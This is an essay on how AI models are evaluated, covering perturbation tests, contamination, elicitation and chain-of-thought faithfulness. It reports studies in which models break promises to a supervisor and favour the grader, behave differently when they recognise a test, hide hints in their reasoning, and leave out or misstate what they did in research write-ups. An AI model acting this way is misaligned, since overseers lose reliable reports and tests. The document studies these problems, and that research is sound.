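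Independent mistakes would explain most of this gap for the best models. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four in a row right 0.97^4, or 88.5%, of the time. The average of 85.8% is not far below that. If the mistakes had all come from a few families that a model could never solve, its score for four in a row would have been nearly as high as its single-try score, and it would have failed those families even with four tries. The best models' mistakes therefore look more like occasional slips than missing abilities. For models at the other end of the range, a single success is a very poor guide to whether they will succeed again.

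Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still have reasoned correctly from its wrong count. The exam is therefore mainly evidence about the generalisation claim, that a model will give correct answers again under slightly different conditions, and only indirect evidence about whether it reasons.

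Kelly and colleagues picked questions that would expose failures, so the error rates do not apply to easy questions in general. The rates may also fall soon, since Google reported significant progress on the exam over the six months before its release. But these results already make the broad conclusion that people drew from *GSM-Symbolic* look dated. When someone varies an elementary question, the leading models of late 2026 make only a few mistakes, mostly about pictures.

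### A test of invention

New items are easy to write for school mathematics but much harder to find for invention, because the tester needs something that is new to the model but that someone has already invented, so that there is something to compare the result with. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's solution. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new technique for the later stages of training a language model, and used SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, as the standard of comparison. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics processor and no internet access.

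Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also slowed training, and when Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out.

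While Epoch was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all, using a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO without mentioning the source. Owen and Bye concluded that memory accounted for most of the score, partly because Astra had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO".

Every model had the same task and scoring, but the task did not test the same ability in each. It tested invention in Sol and Fable 5, while in Astra it largely tested the ability to remember a method and put it into practice. A table of scores would have ranked Astra as the best inventor, although it had the least claim to have invented anything. Epoch could tell the difference because it knew roughly when each model's training data ended and had a record of what each model did. Any test that relies on a recent discovery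 works only until developers train the next models on the publication.

The contaminated runs were still useful. Claude Fable 5.1, which also seemed to know the method, tried to implement it and gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result, so Sol and Fable 5 may have failed partly because they could not carry ideas out, not only because they could not think of any. Supplying the answer to one part of a task is therefore also a control, because it shows which part was causing the difficulty. The models had only one invention to rediscover, though, so the results may not apply to research in general.

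### People fail on changed problems too

People's scores also fall when problems are changed, and nobody concludes that they never reasoned, yet critics often draw that conclusion about models. The standard example is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Only about one person in ten correctly chooses E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In another version with the same logical form, the cards show drinks and ages, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage customer.

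This is a good objection to requiring a system to pass a perturbation test before we say it reasons. People who solve the problem about beer but not the one about letters rely on familiar material, perhaps on a rule of thumb for catching cheats, and most of us would still say that they reason. If a model relies on familiar material in the same way, it would be inconsistent to say that it merely imitates reasoning.

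But the objection does not show that the original score measures general reasoning. If a person or a model can solve such problems only when they are about bars, that success is a poor guide to how they will do with an unfamiliar contract. Changing the problem shows how far an ability extends, which may not be very far in people either.

The objection also assumes that people and models fail on the same changes to a similar degree, which testers can check. Mitchell and Lewis gave both groups the altered alphabets, and only the models' scores fell much. This comparison shows that the new alphabet had not simply made the problems harder for everyone, which the models' scores alone could not show. Kelly and colleagues' rule requiring success every time needs a similar comparison, because a person who answers easy questions correctly 97% of the time would also get all four right only 88.5% of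 the time if the mistakes were independent.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

A control experiment can rule out only an explanation that someone has thought of. Mitchell illustrates this with a 2007 study of whether babies prefer helpful characters. The babies watched a wooden circle with eyes try to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. When offered both shapes, nearly all the babies chose the helper. The researchers' controls ruled out the other explanations they had considered, such as that babies like upward movement.

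In 2012 another group, led by Damian Scarf, noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top of the hill but did not bounce in the other scene, so they varied the bouncing. The babies now tended to choose whichever character had appeared in the scene with the bounce, and when both scenes had one, they chose each character about half the time. Kiley Hamlin, the original study's first author, replied in 2015 that differences in the new scenes might have kept babies from seeing that the circle was trying to climb. In 2024, a much larger repetition of the original experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

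The original researchers had tested the alternative explanations that occurred to them, and it still took five years for someone to notice the bounce. A language model's training data contain far more regularities than a puppet show does, and many of them would never occur to a person, so testers of AI should expect to miss some. Mitchell thinks AI researchers do too little of this back-and-forth, in which each group looks for an explanation that the previous one overlooked.

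With AI systems, a control can also stop working after it is published. Once papers have described the sentence about smaller kiwis, developers can train models on thousands of similar problems. A model might learn to check whether each fact matters, or it might learn only to ignore remarks about size. Either way, it would give the right answer about Oliver's kiwis. To find out which it had learned, a tester would need another change, such as having Oliver throw the small ones away.

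## When a test fails to bring out an ability

Testers change a problem's numbers or add irrelevant sentences to avoid crediting a system with an ability it lacks. They can also make the opposite mistake and conclude from a low score that a system lacks an ability it has. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. Another may be unable to multiply 47 by 86 in their head but able to do it easily on paper.

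### Competence and performance

Psychologists describe such cases using a distinction from Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. Ordinary speech is full of false starts and broken rules, which Chomsky attributed to things like distraction and limited memory. For example, most English speakers understand "the mouse the cat chased ran away" but get lost in "the cheese the mouse the cat chased ate was stale". The longer sentence only applies the same rule twice, so the difficulty is keeping track of the words.

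Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt the distinction between performance and competence to AI. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. These definitions avoid the question of whether a model knows anything. Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers nearly always use the distinction to discount successes and rarely consider that it might explain failures.

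If a defender can always blame a failure on imperfect test conditions, no failure will ever count as evidence that a system lacks an ability. This explanation is credible only if it includes a specific obstacle that a tester can remove, because removing it should raise the score.

### Fair tests for infants and animals

Psychologists who study infants and animals often try a different test when a failure may not reflect a missing ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them puppet shows instead, babies stared longer at an object that floated in the air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

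Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may be because their vocal tracts cannot make the sounds. Researchers therefore had a human family bring up a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is much better evidence than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because signing does not require a vocal tract.

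Elephants had done badly on tests that required them to use sticks to get food. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues hung fruit out of reach of three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington and gave them sticks and something to stand on. None used the sticks to reach the fruit. For six sessions, a seven-year-old male named Kandula did not use his large plastic cube to reach it either. In the seventh, he rolled the cube under the fruit, stood on it with his front feet and reached up. Later he fetched the cube from a hidden passageway, and when it was missing he stood on a tractor tyre or a large ball.

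Foerder and colleagues think sticks made a poor test because an elephant has to curl back the tip of its trunk to hold one, and it needs the tip to smell and feel for food. Earlier experimenters had treated the trunk like a chimpanzee's hand. The book review *Thinking Animals* points out that giving several species the same task does not always mean giving them the same test.

The problem with sticks does not explain why the two females failed. They had a metal tub to stand on, but never moved it towards the fruit in 28 sessions. Yet one of them, Kandula's mother, had several times moved objects to stand on when she was young. If nobody had known that, her test record would have looked like good evidence that she could not do it.

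Firestone wants researchers to make comparisons between people and machines "species-fair" too. Some image-recognition programs, for instance, confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars as a crossword puzzle. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes their answer seem less absurd. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from similar labels, the people agreed with the programs more often than they would have by chance.

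### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers disagreed about whether a test had been fair to language models. For *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. Several members of the Apple team had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks. A program checked every move of each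 solution.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on harder ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model solved almost none of them. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' problem-solving did not generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

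Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original study included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. This objection invalidates the results for those puzzles.

Lawsen also argued that some solutions were too long to write out. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000-token limit for Claude and DeepSeek. Some outputs stopped early, with a note that this was to keep the answer short. Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy.

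However, the token limit affects only the largest puzzles. Lawsen first assumed that models would write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where they failed. After readers pointed out that models do not do this, Lawsen raised the figure to 12 or 13. The models began to fail at around eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen now attributes these failures to the models cutting their answers short before reaching the limit.

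Occasional slips do not explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means it got all 31 moves right 97% of the time, the same error rate per move would predict a success rate of 0.97^(255/31), or about 78%, on the 255 moves that eight disks require. Even a 90% success rate with five disks would predict 42% with eight. The actual rate was close to zero, so something must have changed as the puzzles grew. The model may have stopped early or lost track of the disks.

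Length is even less likely to explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure on River Crossing with three pairs. The puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but the model got only about four moves into it. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples because larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web. This failure, which Lawsen's objections do not explain, suggests that success depended partly on familiarity.

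Lawsen's experiment with programs also has weaknesses. It involved few trials, as Lawsen acknowledges, and the models may have remembered the solution, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Even if they did, they could not reliably carry it out for hundreds of moves. That failure matters to a user who needs all 255 moves, but it does not show that a model cannot work out what the moves should be. The models also date from early 2025, so their scores do not establish a limit for those of late 2026.

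### Elicitation

Asking for a program instead of a list of moves changes the elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, time and training that testers use to bring out an ability. Such changes can affect scores greatly, as the change of harness did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

A model can fail a test because the question also requires an ability other than the one being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Hu and Frank that tested whether models are sensitive to grammar in two ways. One was to ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to check which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The models often did better by the second method, because it did not also require them to answer questions about grammar.

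An earlier study found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than models did. But the people received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models received only the test items. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Testers cannot always tell whether a difficulty is separate from the ability they are testing. Webb and colleagues argue that GPT models did badly on Mitchell and Lewis's altered alphabets because they could not count positions reliably without running code. Millière and Rathkopf reply that people also have to keep track of positions, though this may hinder them less. Counting is a distraction in a test of whether a model sees an analogy, and the tester should let the model run code, but it is part of the task in a test of whether a model can apply an unfamiliar rule unaided.

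A model may also need more computation. Geiping and colleagues built one that can process a sentence many times before it answers. In one item, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big. With more rounds, it switched to "glow sticks". Its parameters were the same throughout, so the early mistake did not show that it could not solve the problem.

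Something inside a system can also keep a test from bringing out an ability. Researchers who looked inside a small network trained on a kind of clock arithmetic found that it had formed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with its results. Judged by its test scores alone, the network would have seemed only to have memorised answers.

However, a tester who gives a model enough help may teach it an ability instead of revealing one it already had. A worked example in the prompt might show the model what kind of answer to give, or it might supply the method. Further training raises the same doubt. A high score therefore shows what the model can do with the help it was given, so the tester has to report what that help was.

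### Models trained only to continue text

Elicitation matters most for base models, which developers have trained to predict the next token but not yet to follow instructions. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) argues that a base model's output may not be an attempt at a correct answer. Its training data include textbooks that present a common mistake and then explain what is wrong with it. After the word "Answer", a base model might therefore produce a wrong option followed by an explanation of the error. A marking program that checks only the chosen letter would count this as a failure of reasoning.

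To illustrate the problem, Chan and colleagues gave base models the text "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and let them continue. "Sam made dinner" follows logically. They then changed the second sentence to "Sam made dinner". "Ann had lunch" does not follow from this, since Sam might have made dinner even if Ann hadn't had lunch. But a simple copying routine would produce both conclusions by finding the name that has appeared only once and repeating it along with the words that came after it.

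The test used 7,600 valid prompts and 7,600 invalid ones on 13 base models. Most of the models answered most prompts with the sentence that copying would produce, whether or not it followed logically. A researcher might have concluded that these models were reasoning logically if the test had used only valid prompts, or committing a fallacy if it had used only invalid ones.

The results fit the copying routine but do not prove that the models used it, because a person who takes "if" to mean "if and only if" would draw the same conclusions. Chan and colleagues point out that the models that did not fit the pattern mostly made similar mistakes, such as writing "Ann had dinner", which look more like faulty copying than careful logic.

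Chan and colleagues recommend testing models that have been trained to follow instructions, because a wrong answer from such a model is more likely to be a failed attempt at the right one. They acknowledge that the distinction between these models and base models is not sharp, since developers often include examples of instructions and answers in a base model's training data. They also accept that a base model's scores help predict how well it will do after further training. But if its score rises after that training, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better reasoning and how much from following instructions.

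### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Anthropic warns that a model trained to follow instructions may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated. Its score then depends partly on how it responds to being tested.

Reinforcement learning may be part of the reason. A program called a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers want.

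Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For the first copy, the documents described a grader that preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and users who preferred ordinary loops. For the second copy, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. For example, if the first copy used list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap of 50 percentage points would measure how far the model sided with the grader. Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences helps to rule out the possibility that the documents had just made one style more prominent.

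The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions tended to favour the grader more. To validate the method, the team trained other models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurements matched the party each model had been trained to favour every time.

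In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards completing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
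|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A test of promise-keeping would therefore have given the late version a score of 13% or 91%, depending on what the model had learned about its grader. The low score would not have meant that the model was unable to keep a promise. Likewise, a copy that avoided list comprehensions might still have been able to write them.

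The effect varied from task to task, and training on documents may change more than the intended belief. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. This is still good evidence that behaviour can depend on what a model expects a grader to reward, because the effect was large in the late version and was absent or nearly absent when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other.

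Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a more general argument about such cases. A policy is a rule that determines how a system responds in every situation. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about a model, each implying a different policy, and let D be a possible record of its behaviour in a test. If

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D,

then both hypotheses make every possible record equally likely, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. Because every test is finite, there will always be policies that agree throughout the test and differ elsewhere.

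The same is true of examinations for people. Testing a model is harder still if its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. Shieber's argument from a small random sample to a vast range of inputs assumes that the system treats the sampled questions like any others. If it doesn't, adding more questions of the same kind will not help. Santos-Grueiro discusses whether models have the goals their developers intended, but the reasoning applies equally to abilities. A model that lacks an ability and one that uses it only outside tests could produce the same test results.

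Tests can still find real failures and show how a model behaves under the conditions tested, and Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that they are pointless. The argument includes no estimate of how likely the rival policies are, and an evaluator who knows how developers trained a model may have good reason to dismiss many of them. Santos-Grueiro thinks telling the rest apart would require information beyond inputs and outputs, such as evidence from inside the model.

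### What a failure is evidence for

A failure shows that a system got certain items wrong under certain conditions. If the system keeps failing, a buyer can reasonably expect it to fail on similar items under similar conditions, and may not care whether a better prompt would have helped. The claim that the system lacks the ability needs more support, because it also covers conditions nobody has tried.

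One success can show that an ability is present, if luck, memorised answers and shortcuts are unlikely explanations. To show that it is absent, a tester would have to rule out every prompt, tool and amount of time that might have brought it out. A mathematical proof can occasionally do this, such as the proof that a single forward pass can perform only a fixed number of successive steps. Otherwise, the evidence only makes absence more or less probable.

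Suppose a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability. If it has the ability, a given prompt has a 30% chance of bringing it out. If it lacks the ability, it has a 1% chance of succeeding anyway. One success would raise the tester's confidence that the model has the ability from 50% to 97%, while one failure would lower it only to 41%. After failures with five independent methods, it would fall to 15%. (These numbers are invented, and on an easy public test a failure can be more informative than a success.)

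Failures add up like this only if the methods are independent, and five experiments that all required elephants to hold sticks would not be independent. Testers can make a stronger case that an ability is missing by varying the method, as Nim's teachers did when they replaced speech with signs, and by checking that each method brings out the ability in systems known to have it.

Even then, researchers may draw too broad a conclusion from a failure. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image-recognition networks performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The networks could tell whether shapes were touching or one was inside the other, and Firestone found no difference in test conditions that would excuse the failure. The researchers had concluded that feedforward networks, in which signals travel in one direction only, were fundamentally unable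 to learn same-different relations well. Five months after Firestone's article, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that networks might not need feedback for visual reasoning tasks. The nine networks' failure was weak evidence about what other feedforward networks could learn.

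## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

When test scores cannot settle how a model works, readers can also examine its chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. This text is an output, so it is also behaviour, even when it reads like careful working. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, it is part of the input from which the model produces its answer, so it can help to produce the answer whether or not it describes how the model got there. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer.

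### Valid, causal and complete steps

A teacher who reads a pupil's working usually assumes that the steps are correct, that the pupil reached the answer by following them, and that nothing important is missing. Each assumption can fail on its own. On the problem about a price that rises and then falls by 20%, a pupil might copy the answer from a neighbour and then write out Asha's derivation, which is valid but isn't how the pupil got the answer. Another pupil might reach an answer by following the written steps but make a mistake in one of them, taking 20% of 120 to be 22 and concluding that the price fell by 2%. A third might solve the problem with valid steps after a friend whispered "start from 100", but leave the friend's hint out of the written account.

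Nwadike and colleagues call a chain of thought valid if each step obeys the rules of its subject and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. Whether the chain is faithful depends on whether its steps caused the answer and on what they leave out. Under a process definition of reasoning, a valid chain is not enough to show that the system reasoned. *Putting reasons back into reasoning* holds that a system draws an inference only if it accepts the conclusion because the premise is a good reason for it. Its example is a model that spots contradictions between sentences only by looking for a negation, a shortcut that works on every pair in the test. Such a model could also learn to add a valid explanation to each answer.

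A model can write valid steps and still give a wrong answer. *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning* reports that GPT-4o, when translating a strand of RNA into a protein, explained the rules correctly and identified the right amino acids in the right order, then gave a different sequence as its final answer. Conversely, the neuroscientist Andrea Gregor de Varda says in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* that models' written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

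### What people can report about their own thinking

People also give wrong accounts of how they reached a decision. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

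Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold both, and the task was to tie them together. One solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident. They typically found the solution within a minute, but fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped them.

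K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that a report's reliability depends on how the researcher obtains it. People can usually say what they are thinking about while they work on a problem, and doing so may slow them down but changes their thinking little. If a researcher asks them afterwards why they did something, they may have to guess. Watson's colleague, who puzzled aloud over the nickel pan, was close to the first case. Even then, people can't report an influence they never noticed, and the position of the stockings was presumably such an influence.

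Like thinking aloud, a chain of thought comes before the answer. But Ericsson and Simon based their conclusion on how human attention and memory work, so it does not automatically apply to language models. In the statistics blog post *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, Jessica (2026) criticises people who excuse models on the grounds that humans misreport their reasoning too. Both kinds of report may be imperfect, but there is no solid reason to think that similar processes produce them. The human experiments are more useful as a method. Maier knew what had helped people because he had arranged the help himself, and testers can do the same with a model.

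### Planting a hint

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used hints to test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one option. If the model switched to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged this in its chain of thought. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

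Young then tested 12 models with public parameters, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Others put it in a tag labelled "answer key", said that the grading program expected it, or said that someone had obtained it from the answer key without permission. The last kind added no text but moved the wrong answer to the top of the list of options.

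The five written hints changed 10,276 answers to the suggested option. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the chains of thought for these answers as acknowledging reliance on the hint. Young also used another method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models. The table gives the results for half of the tested models.

| Model | Acknowledged the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to the phrase search and three models |
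|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 74.8% does not show that models have become more open about hints, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. The results also depend heavily on whether Claude Sonnet 4 or a phrase search does the scoring. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. For the professor's hint, the overall rate was 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 97.3% with the phrase search. Many chains presumably mentioned the professor but then argued for the professor's answer on other grounds, and the two methods score such cases differently.

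The lowest acknowledgement rate, 35.5%, was for the hint about an earlier conversation. Only 650 answers changed with this hint, and some of those might have changed anyway. Moving the option to the top of the list changed 186 answers, which gives a rough upper limit for changes due to chance. If 186 of the 650 changes were due to chance, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50%, so about half of the hint's real effects would still go unmentioned.

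In another experiment that Young cites, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A shortcut in a benchmark is a helpful hint because it leads to the answer marked correct. A chain of thought may therefore be least informative about the influences that inflate scores.

These experiments also require access to the chain of thought, which companies often withhold for their leading models. Final answers are a poor substitute. By a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suspects that models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to select an answer and didn't ask for an explanation.

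### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network computes many things at once, and a short text can't mention them all. Zaman and Srivastava ran each question many times and calculated the probability that at least one of several chains would mention the hint. For one small model given the professor's hint, the probability was close to 90% with 16 chains. They take this to mean that the model often used the hint without having room to mention it.

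The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it would be 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%. That figure rises with the number of chains whenever a single chain's chance is above zero, whatever the reason for the omissions. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that this measure alone can't show whether a model was reasoning from the hint every time. Someone checking a benchmark answer usually has one chain to read, and at the same rate it would omit the hint 87% of the time.

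Their other experiment is more informative, because it measures whether a chain that never mentions the hint still transmits its influence. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the suggested option. The old chain is the one it wrote without the hint, and the new chain is the one it wrote with it. Then

direct effect = p(hint, old chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new chain) − p(no hint, old chain).

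Suppose p is 10% with no hint and the old chain. If adding the hint while keeping the old chain raises p to 25%, the direct effect is 15 percentage points. If using the new chain without the hint raises p to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the new chains influenced the answers even though they did not mention the professor.

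So these chains did influence the model's answers, but they could still mislead a reader. A model might lean towards option C because of the professor, write an argument for C, and then be more likely to choose C because of the argument. The argument would be a cause of the answer, but the chain would omit why the model argued for C. It is fair to call such a chain incomplete, but the missing reason is what an evaluator needs to tell whether the model used a shortcut.

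### Editing a step

A tester can also change the chain of thought directly. In the problem where Lena buys 4 bags of 6 rolls and gives away 5, a model writes that 4 × 6 = 24, so 24 − 5 = 19. The tester stops it after the first step, changes 24 to 26, and lets it continue. If it answers 21, it took the number from the written step. If it answers 19, it may have worked out the answer without using the step, or noticed the mistake and corrected it. The tester can look for a written correction, but *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models sometimes correct their own errors without saying so, which makes an unchanged answer harder to interpret than a changed one.

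Young describes 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them. The effect on the models' answers varied considerably from task to task, so faithfulness is not a fixed property of a model. A cruder test replaces the whole chain with three dots. Zaman and Srivastava did this with chains that had omitted a hint, and in many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, while the rest stayed the same without any of the written reasoning.

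Hao and colleagues tested whether models act on a sentence inserted into their chain of thought. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where Albert Einstein almost always appears. They then inserted a sentence, written as if the model had produced it, saying that it must avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists before the insertion. Afterwards, it appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of those from two Qwen models. The models evidently can act on what is in their chains of thought. However, the inserted sentence was an explicit command, and models may not use other kinds of steps, such as a line of arithmetic, in the same way.

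When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, DeepSeek-R1 gave the inserted reason 5% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 1% of the time. The models more often gave respectable reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The larger Qwen model gave the inserted reason 18% of the time, which rose to 71% when that reason was milder. The scoring was strict because a reply counted only if the model presented the reason as its own, although the researchers had written it. Even so, the results fit Ericsson and Simon's warning about asking for reasons afterwards. Similarly, a model can add two numbers by one method and describe a different one when asked.

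### Thinking time in people and models

Even if the content of a chain of thought is unreliable, its length might indicate effort, as response times do in people. De Varda and colleagues at MIT tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, which were of seven types, and compared people's response times with the number of tokens the models wrote.

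Problems that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that for DeepSeek-R1 the average correlation among problems of the same type was 0.57, which means that the number of tokens accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. When they compared the averages for each type, the correlation was 0.97, but this is based on only seven pairs of averages. Arithmetic was the quickest type and coloured-grid puzzles were the slowest.

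Critics doubted that the number of reasoning tokens measured effort. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning chains on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the chains. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn to write more about difficult problems because the solutions to those problems in their training data are longer, not because the models need the extra computation.

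Hu and Wang found finer similarities between people and models that a simple habit of writing more is less likely to explain. People take longer over sums that involve carrying when the numbers are in digits, but the difference is small and unreliable when they are in words. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same pattern, and a smaller model's did so less clearly. Hu and Wang also tried three reasoning-effort settings, and the match with people stayed almost the same. But the settings barely changed the length of the chains on several tasks, so this result is little evidence of what would happen if the model actually reasoned for longer or shorter.

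Reasoning models' token counts might track people's response times simply because both rise with question length. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which studied inferences to a likely explanation, found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and people's response times. But GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still clearly tracked those times after the researchers allowed for length. Comparing token counts between models is riskier. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that wordiness varied about ninefold among 25 models, so a longer chain from a different model doesn't necessarily mean more work.

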